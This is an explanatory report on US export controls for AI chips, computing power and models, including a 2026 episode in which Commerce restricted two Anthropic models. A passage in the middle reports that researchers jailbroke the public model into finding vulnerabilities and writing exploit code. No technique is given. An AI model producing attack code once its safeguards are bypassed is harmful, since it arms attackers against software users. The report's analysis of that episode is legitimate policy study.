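# Partial compliance with export controls on AI technology

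## What export controls on AI cover and what it means to comply in part

An export control requires a government's permission to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to civilian products with military uses. In October 2022 the United States began applying them to hardware used for artificial intelligence, mainly to slow China's military modernization. It has since extended them to rented computing power and, in June 2026, to AI models. Partial compliance means accepting some of a control's obligations and declining others, either openly or by negotiation.

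Most of these controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a US Commerce Department agency. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on civilian technology with military uses. But the United States does not make everything it wants to control. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced AI chips, and that Japan is also a major maker of chipmaking equipment. After the 2022 rules, a US official told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The countries and companies whose help Washington needs therefore have some room to bargain over how much they help.

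### Chips, machines, computing power and models

On October 7, 2022, BIS added high-performance chips to its control list, along with the computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them. It reasoned that the chips could help China design weapons, modernize its military faster and run mass surveillance, and it restated this reasoning in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

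Whether a chip falls under the control depends mostly on its total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that BIS (2023) adopted when it revised the rule a year later:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

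One example is the Nvidia H100, the chip on which many of the well-known models of 2023 and 2024 ran. Nvidia rates it at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824, usually rounded to 16,000. This is more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category of the control starts. The chip does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same and a seller cannot lower it by quoting a different precision. A second test, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip. It brings in small chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, which a buyer could combine in large numbers.

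Export controls cover chipmaking machines because a country that can make advanced chips itself doesn't need to import them. BIS added more machines to the control list in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it also added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on.

Computing power is harder to control than either, because a customer can use a chip without possessing it, for example by renting time on a cluster in another country. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes this as a strain on a system that regulators built around items that can be shipped. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but apparently could rent them abroad. BIS first addressed this through license conditions. From January 2026, anyone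 applying to sell certain chips to China had to list the remote users located in China and seven other countries, or with parent companies there (Federal Register, 2026). In November 2026 it issued a general rule, which it presented as closing off circumvention through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license for chips going to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. Dividing that threshold by the H100's TPP score gives about 760 chips, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. TechCrunch's estimate is about 750, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

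Controls on models are the newest. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control list entry for the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The order ended on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the administration removed the entry for model weights in November 2026.

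### How US rules apply to people abroad

An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license. The phrase, defined in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, means only that the United States claims jurisdiction over the item. Whether the sender needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for a small embargoed group that includes Iran. A foreign-made server worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled US components would therefore be covered if it were going to Iran, but not if it were going to most other countries. For some sensitive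 items, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the permitted share at zero.

US controls also continue to apply after the first sale. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, so a company in Kuala Lumpur may need a US license to ship a server to Bangkok even if no American takes part in the deal. A change of user or use within one foreign country, which the regulations call an in-country transfer, can also require a license.

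Many AI chips are made outside the United States, so controls based on origin alone would miss them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if an essential piece of equipment in the plant that made it, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Each version of the rule adds a condition about where the item is going or who will get it. For advanced AI chips, that condition covers any destination in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. In December 2024, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with US tools. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip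 on earth now counts as American for this purpose.

For one class of lithography equipment, the permitted share of US content is zero unless the country that first exported the machine has put that equipment on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a BIS footnote. This exception matters for partial compliance because a government that adopts the control itself frees some of its exporters from the American one.

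The remaining grounds concern uses and people. BIS can require a license for an unlisted item if the sender knows it will go into a forbidden end use, such as a supercomputer in China or a factory there making advanced chips. It can also control what Americans do. According to CSIS, BIS told all "US persons", including companies, in October 2022 that they needed a license for any activity supporting advanced chip production in China, even if no American items were transferred.

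Since October 2023, BIS has required a license for advanced chips that are "for" a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, chiefly China. This requirement applies wherever the chips are delivered. Before the November 2026 rule, a seller could therefore ship without a license to a locally owned company in Singapore but not to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), license requirements before that rule covered any buyer in about 40 countries, plus companies with such parents anywhere in the world.

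Finally, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code (the compiled form that a machine runs), published material, or fundamental research meant for publication. How it applies to AI models is unsettled. An employee who handles the weights probably receives technology. An ordinary user sends prompts and gets answers without seeing weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release.

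### Licenses, lists and sanctions

A license is the government's permission for a particular controlled transfer. CSIS sorts license requirements by what triggers them: the item, the user, the use, or a service that an American performs. The best-known user-based requirement is the Entity List, where BIS names companies, institutes and people whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Huawei is on the list, so anyone who wants to send it items subject to the EAR has to apply for a license. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company through a private notice called an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, each aimed at specific counterparties and often ahead of a public rule.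 The Anthropic letter was also an is-informed letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

The effect of a license requirement depends on how BIS has said it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS almost always refuses. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open, and under a presumption of approval the application is close to a formality. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable products from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China. Exporters still needed a license, but sales that had been close to banned became possible under certain conditions.

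Sanctions restrict dealings with a named state, company or person in order to change or punish conduct, whereas export controls broadly restrict particular items. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most sanctions. A bank transfer or an insurance policy can breach a sanction with no goods involved. Under an export control, a foreign buyer may be free to order anything that is not on the control list.

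Export controls and sanctions also rest on different statutes, with different limits. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that OFAC's powers extend to property in which a foreigner has an interest, and that its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred OFAC from restricting "informational materials", a limit the export control statute lacks, and OFAC has no direct counterpart to the is-informed letter. Secondary sanctions reach furthest, since they penalize a third party for dealing with the target even when the deal has no connection to the United States.

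Export controls and sanctions overlap in practice. The US Entity List is an export control, but it names specific parties, as sanctions do. The European Union has no such list in its export control law, and CSIS finds that the EU has to use its sanctions powers to restrict a specific company.

### Whether a state is bound and whether a company is exposed

People discussing who "follows" US controls often confuse whether a government has a legal duty to apply a control with whether a company in that country risks something by ignoring it.

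The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items and the people who handle them, and do not bind foreign governments. When officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security carry out checks abroad, the regulations require them to follow the host country's laws as far as possible. A state takes on duties only through its own legislation or by agreement with other states. The main agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, adds items only by consensus, includes Russia, and rules out measures aimed at a particular country. Governments that wanted to join the US chip controls have therefore used domestic law. The Netherlands relied on an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets member states act alone for reasons of public security, and Japan relied on a foreign trade act of 1949. CSIS found in its survey that most allies could do more under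 their existing laws. It concluded that weak alignment with Washington reflects limited willingness and enforcement capacity as well as missing legal powers, which seems right to me given the evidence it collected.

A company can be exposed to US export controls whatever its own government decides. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, BIS reached a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company whose subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a foundry on the Entity List. The transfer took place entirely inside China, and the company's home government had no part in the rule. A company can also be exposed without being penalized, if it depends on suppliers who will not sell to it without a US license.

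A government can thus say truthfully that it does not apply a US control while its largest exporters fully comply with that control. If a country has its own licensing law, exporters there must follow that law even for machines with no American content. When US rules also apply, the EAR provide that complying with one country's law does not excuse a company for breaking the other's.

### What counts as partial compliance

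A party partially complies with an obligation or request when it could have accepted the whole, genuinely accepts some of it, and openly refuses the rest. Several kinds of conduct look similar but are not partial compliance.

A company that ships H200s to China under a BIS license complies in full, even though the chips end up in China, because the license is part of the control. A company that designs a chip to score just under the limit also complies in full as a matter of law. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia legally sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips. BIS judged that they offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and tightened the rule in 2023. Such products meet the terms of a control but defeat some of its purpose, and states that issue controls tend to react to them much as they react to open refusal.

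Overcompliance, the opposite of partial compliance, means refusing dealings that the law allows. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" by cutting off legitimate trade out of caution. BIS did not accept that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the text.

A state that never accepted an export control is a non-participant, and calling it partially compliant assumes a duty it never had. It starts to comply in part when it agrees to some of the issuing state's requests, such as inspections or a license requirement on some goods.

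Evasion differs from partial compliance because the evader conceals violations and claims to comply fully. A party that complies in part tells the issuing state what it will not do, or at least does not disguise it. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about a network that allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong.

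However, what counts as compliance can change after the fact. Data centers in Southeast Asia openly rented advanced chips to Chinese customers, reading the 2023 rule to cover chips "for" a Chinese company only if that company received them. In November 2026 BIS declared that "for" had always included chips whose main remote user was a Chinese customer, meaning one with more than half of the total computing power, and it advised companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past deployments contestable. If they hold, deployments that seemed fully compliant were violations from the start.

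### The lines along which compliance divides

A party that accepts only part of a control has to decide where its compliance ends. The states that issue controls draw many of the possible lines through exemptions, thresholds and conditions, and a line already in the rule is the easiest for another party to defend. For that reason, most of the examples here come from US measures.

- By item: the January 2026 policy opened case-by-case review for the H200 class of chips and left Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation out.
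- By party: on June 26, 2026, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, Commerce let Anthropic provide its Mythos 5 model to the organizations named in an annex, and to their foreign employees, without a license.
- By activity: selling a chip, servicing it and giving access to it are separate acts. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply companies with Chinese parents, but did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using and servicing chips they already had.
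- By end use: the November 2026 rule exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users, provided the operator files a report.
- By amount: an exporter of H200s must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to US users.
- By time: data centers already serving Chinese companies above the November threshold got 90 days to obtain a license. A year earlier, in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the agency had put off until November 9, 2026 a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies that listed entities own.
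- By form: the same cooperation can rest on a statute, a private undertaking or informal help. The Dutch licensing regulation of June 2023 is law. Letting US officials visit a warehouse to see whether the chips are there may involve no new law at all, and BIS has carried out such an end-use check in Singapore.

The form of a control also affects how much outsiders can find out about it. A statute is public, and exporters can read and contest it. The June 26 letter records that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models, but does not specify what that commitment contains.

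## How a lab answers an order covering its own models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied an export control to two AI models that Anthropic was already selling. The order required Anthropic to get a license to serve foreign nationals, but not Americans. Anthropic obeyed, objected publicly, and switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic had made promises about these models and future ones. In the same month OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, agreed to a request to hold back a new model.

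### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop risky cybersecurity work. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

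Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Officials asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, according to one official, the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents that account alongside Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a handful of minor, already known flaws. Whichever account is right, Anthropic's one open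 refusal came before the order, when compliance was still voluntary.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it must apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter, the requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person" anywhere, including deemed exports inside the United States, and would last "until further notice". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. His stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not explain how.

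Anthropic answered the same night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it would comply but disagreed with the order. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop practically every new release. It later tested other models on the vulnerability for which Fable had written attack code, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger version. The government published no evidence. Anthropic had an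 obvious interest in its own result, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

Technical staff from both sides met at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and talked almost daily after that. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the Mythos license requirement for a list of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. He left Fable under the order and, Axios reported, reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

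Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

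### OpenAI's limited release

On June 25, a day before the partial return of Mythos, news came out that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. No letter imposed a license requirement, and OpenAI had no legal duty to agree.

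OpenAI agreed anyway, and launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, a condition OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI used milder wording, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. After further testing, officials cleared a general launch, which took place on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman spoke that day of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said that OpenAI had made many changes along the way.

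OpenAI therefore waited 13 days for its general release, while Fable was offline for nearly three weeks. The gap is smaller than one might expect given that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused, although OpenAI's delay cut off no existing customers because its model was unreleased. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the Anthropic order as an implicit threat behind every later request. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came close to agreeing at a House hearing in July. When asked how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

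The process remains formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 lets developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, so a lab that wants to accept part of the framework cannot learn its full contents from public documents.

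### What a lab can do, and what it costs

The letter explained how to apply for a license. But an individually validated license suits an exporter with a short list of buyers, and Anthropic had a mass-market product. The criteria for approval were also unclear. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his criteria and timeline for issuing licenses and for rescinding the requirement. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, has the full list of twelve questions. Access returned through new letters from Lutnick that removed the license requirement, first for some users and then for all.

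In principle, separating users by nationality would have satisfied the order with the least disruption, because Americans could have kept their access. But a user's location doesn't show whether they are a foreign person. A Canadian engineer in Chicago counted as one unless she had permanent residence, while an American in Paris did not. To apply the rule, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each user, including everyone using a business account. It had no reliable way to check this in real time and no grace period to build one. Labs already refuse some customers, such as Chinese-owned companies, but a lab can check a company's ownership once for the whole account.

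Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider internal controls on the nationality of their users. A lab with such controls could obey the next order in part, but it would also be collecting identity documents at great scale and would have made a nationality ban much easier to impose. Rozenshtein points out that sorting people by nationality also shuts out the lab's own foreign researchers, who may be needed to fix the flaw.

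The remaining option was to withdraw the models for everyone, which was quick and certain. It protected Anthropic from penalties that can reach 20 years in prison for willful violations of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the export regulations. But the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). American security teams with no connection to any foreign military also lost access. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

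The order named two models, and every other Anthropic model stayed available. For those two, permitted users were hard to separate from forbidden ones, because nearly every customer's workforce included both, as did Anthropic's own. A chipmaker under a similar order could hold back some shipments and send the rest, since it knows who its buyers are. Anthropic ran a single service for people it couldn't identify, and the order took effect at once. Serving a forbidden user risked criminal penalties, while refusing a permitted one risked only lost revenue. Under those conditions a company will refuse permitted users to be sure of refusing the forbidden ones. For American customers this was overcompliance in the strict sense, though it is hard to see what else Anthropic could have done that Friday evening.

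Release to approved users became workable two weeks later because Lutnick had exempted organizations together with their foreign employees, and a lab can check whether an organization is on a list. The drawback is that the government chooses the customers. It can remove an organization from the list or object to partners the lab has already picked. Semafor, for example, reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Consumers and smaller firms do not benefit from such a list.

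Complying under protest is only slightly riskier than complying without objection, and it puts the company's objections on record while the facts are fresh. Its weakness is that the company has to protest the order while negotiating with the government. On June 12 Anthropic called the order a departure from the transparent, fair process it wanted for blocking unsafe releases. Twelve days later, The Next Web quoted a statement in which the company said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

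The order covered two models, but the commitments Anthropic negotiated to end the dispute extend to future ones. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat reports, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so not all of them were concessions.

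The undertakings may not have persuaded Lutnick. On June 12 an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that account, the order was meant to buy time and would have ended at about the same date whatever Anthropic offered. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic had a reason to settle quickly, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would not like a product that officials could switch off.

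A company loses little by lobbying. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The House members' letter asked for answers by June 26, the day Lutnick made his first exemption. It is unknown whether either letter influenced him. Outside pressure will probably help more in the next case than in this one, because only Congress can create the statutory process that Anthropic says it wants.

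Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That label followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security noted speculation that the export order continued this treatment. A lawsuit might have tested that, but it would also have set Anthropic against the officials it was negotiating with, over a product losing value every week and on legal questions no court had answered.

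### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal question is what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a person abroad types a prompt and gets a reply. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which fit the regulations best because anyone who has them can run the model. But the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls, so a rule about weights would apply to some foreign employees and to no ordinary users.

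Commerce could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define controlled "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. Banning every answer because some might be dangerous is also justified only if the safeguards do not work, which was in dispute.

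BIS's past positions weigh against the remaining possibility, that access itself is an export. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June. A 2016 BIS rule added that merely being able to access technology does not "release" it.

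Commerce's best available reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability this way, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the model, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay responds that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The analogy is good but not decisive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering and the rule's drafters were not thinking about either.

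Congress has acted as though BIS lacks this power. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items and punish violations. Crowell & Moring (2026) explained then that BIS did not consider cloud computing services exports. Under the bill, according to Baker McKenzie, the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote (Caixin Global, 2026). The new one was still pending on June 25, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Courts give limited weight to bills that have not become law, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. But the sponsor, Michael Lawler,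 said that, as written, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Rep. Lawler's office, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). Even BIS's rule on rented computing power regulates the shipment of chips to data centers, not the renting itself.

So until Congress acts, the better reading seems to be that ordinary use of a model is not an export. Lutnick's June order required a license for exports and transfers of the models, so if use is neither, the order did not restrict it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reported (an API lets other companies' software use a model). If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its foreign users too, but no company would want to risk prosecution to test that reading.

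### The two legal grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. It allows interim controls and gives telling a person that a license is required as an example, so the form of the letter has some support in the statute. The House members asked whether Commerce had met the requirement for interagency work and public notice before the government identifies a technology as one of these. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That is ordinary practice under the regulations, but it is unclear whether it satisfies this section of the statute.

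The other ground is an EAR provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give such a finding a factual basis, but it calls it unprecedented to require a license on that basis for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. An intelligence service can open an account through a front in any country, and Commerce could argue that this justifies the broader requirement. But the same risk exists for most things BIS controls, and if it were enough, the provision would hardly need a list of countries.

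The Harvard essay also mentions an exception in the EAR that Anthropic might be able to use, for software that a company has already distributed widely. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable but kept the model itself private.

### What the courts can review

People who think a federal agency has acted without evidence or skipped a required step usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Export Control Reform Act exempts what officials do under it from that law's rules on public notice and comment and on judicial review. A plaintiff must therefore argue either that officials went beyond any power the export control statute gives them, which courts accept only in clear cases, or that they violated the Constitution.

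Free speech is the constitutional claim with the most history. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish strong encryption software abroad, and treated posting it on the internet as an export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the license rule was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions, and did not provide for prompt court review. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000,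 and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case about code he wanted to put on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules, but did not decide whether the old ones were lawful.

These cases give a lab limited help. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish something that others could read, while Anthropic was selling the use of a system whose inner workings it keeps secret, and people don't read model weights for their ideas. A user's claim to receive the model's answers is probably closer to an ordinary speech claim, since the answers are text. The cases' reasoning about discretion applies best to the order, because a license requirement that lasts "until further notice" and has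 no published criteria has the defects that troubled the Bernstein panel. But a court would first have to decide that the order restricted speech at all.

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It had built its platform on Fable and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law that underlies most sanctions. Anthropic was not a party to the case, which suited it because it could go on negotiating while a customer tested the order in court.

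Legion dropped the suit after access returned, and the court never ruled on whether access is an export or whether Lutnick had the authority he cited. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reported the dismissal on July 31.

Challenges to US export controls have often ended this way. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms maker's appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department dropped its policy of denying the company's license applications. The Second Circuit (2020) avoided deciding a constitutional challenge to the arms-export rules by finding that the rules did not cover what the plaintiff planned to do. The Western District of Texas's *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) describes a long fight over files for 3D-printed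 guns, in which the government argued that the speech and procedure claims were moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files.

However, a defendant cannot normally end a case just by stopping the conduct if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick had reserved that freedom in his June 30 letter. A plaintiff with the money and patience to continue could have shown the judge the letter, but Legion had less reason to do so because it had its model back.

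## Products and services built to stay inside the limits

A chipmaker facing an export control usually has more time than Anthropic had in June 2026, and it can change its product. Since 2022 Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has made a series of chips for China that fall just under the US limit at the time, and US officials have responded by moving the limit. The leading American labs have mostly been stricter than the law requires, refusing customers they could legally serve.

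### From the A800 to the H20

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. The general rule followed in October. Its first version covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

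To stay within the export limits, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that kept the same processors but had slower links between chips. The A800, based on the A100, moved 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800 moved 400 where the H100 moved 900. Both were legal to sell without a license. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders with Nvidia worth $5 billion. Good engineers could work around the slower links with some extra work. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its staff wrote custom code to manage the traffic between them.

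In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its test of the speed of links between chips and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the change as an attempt to stop chip designers from selling products designed to fall just below the limits. Slower links don't reduce TPP, so the H800 had the same TPP as the H100 and now also needed a license. That December Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the new limits and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

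Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, and this time it had to cut the processor. BIS now controlled chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if they were also dense enough, and the H20 came in at 2,368. Nvidia left the links at full speed and gave the chip faster memory than the H100 had. Its specifications show where it made each cut:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
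| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |

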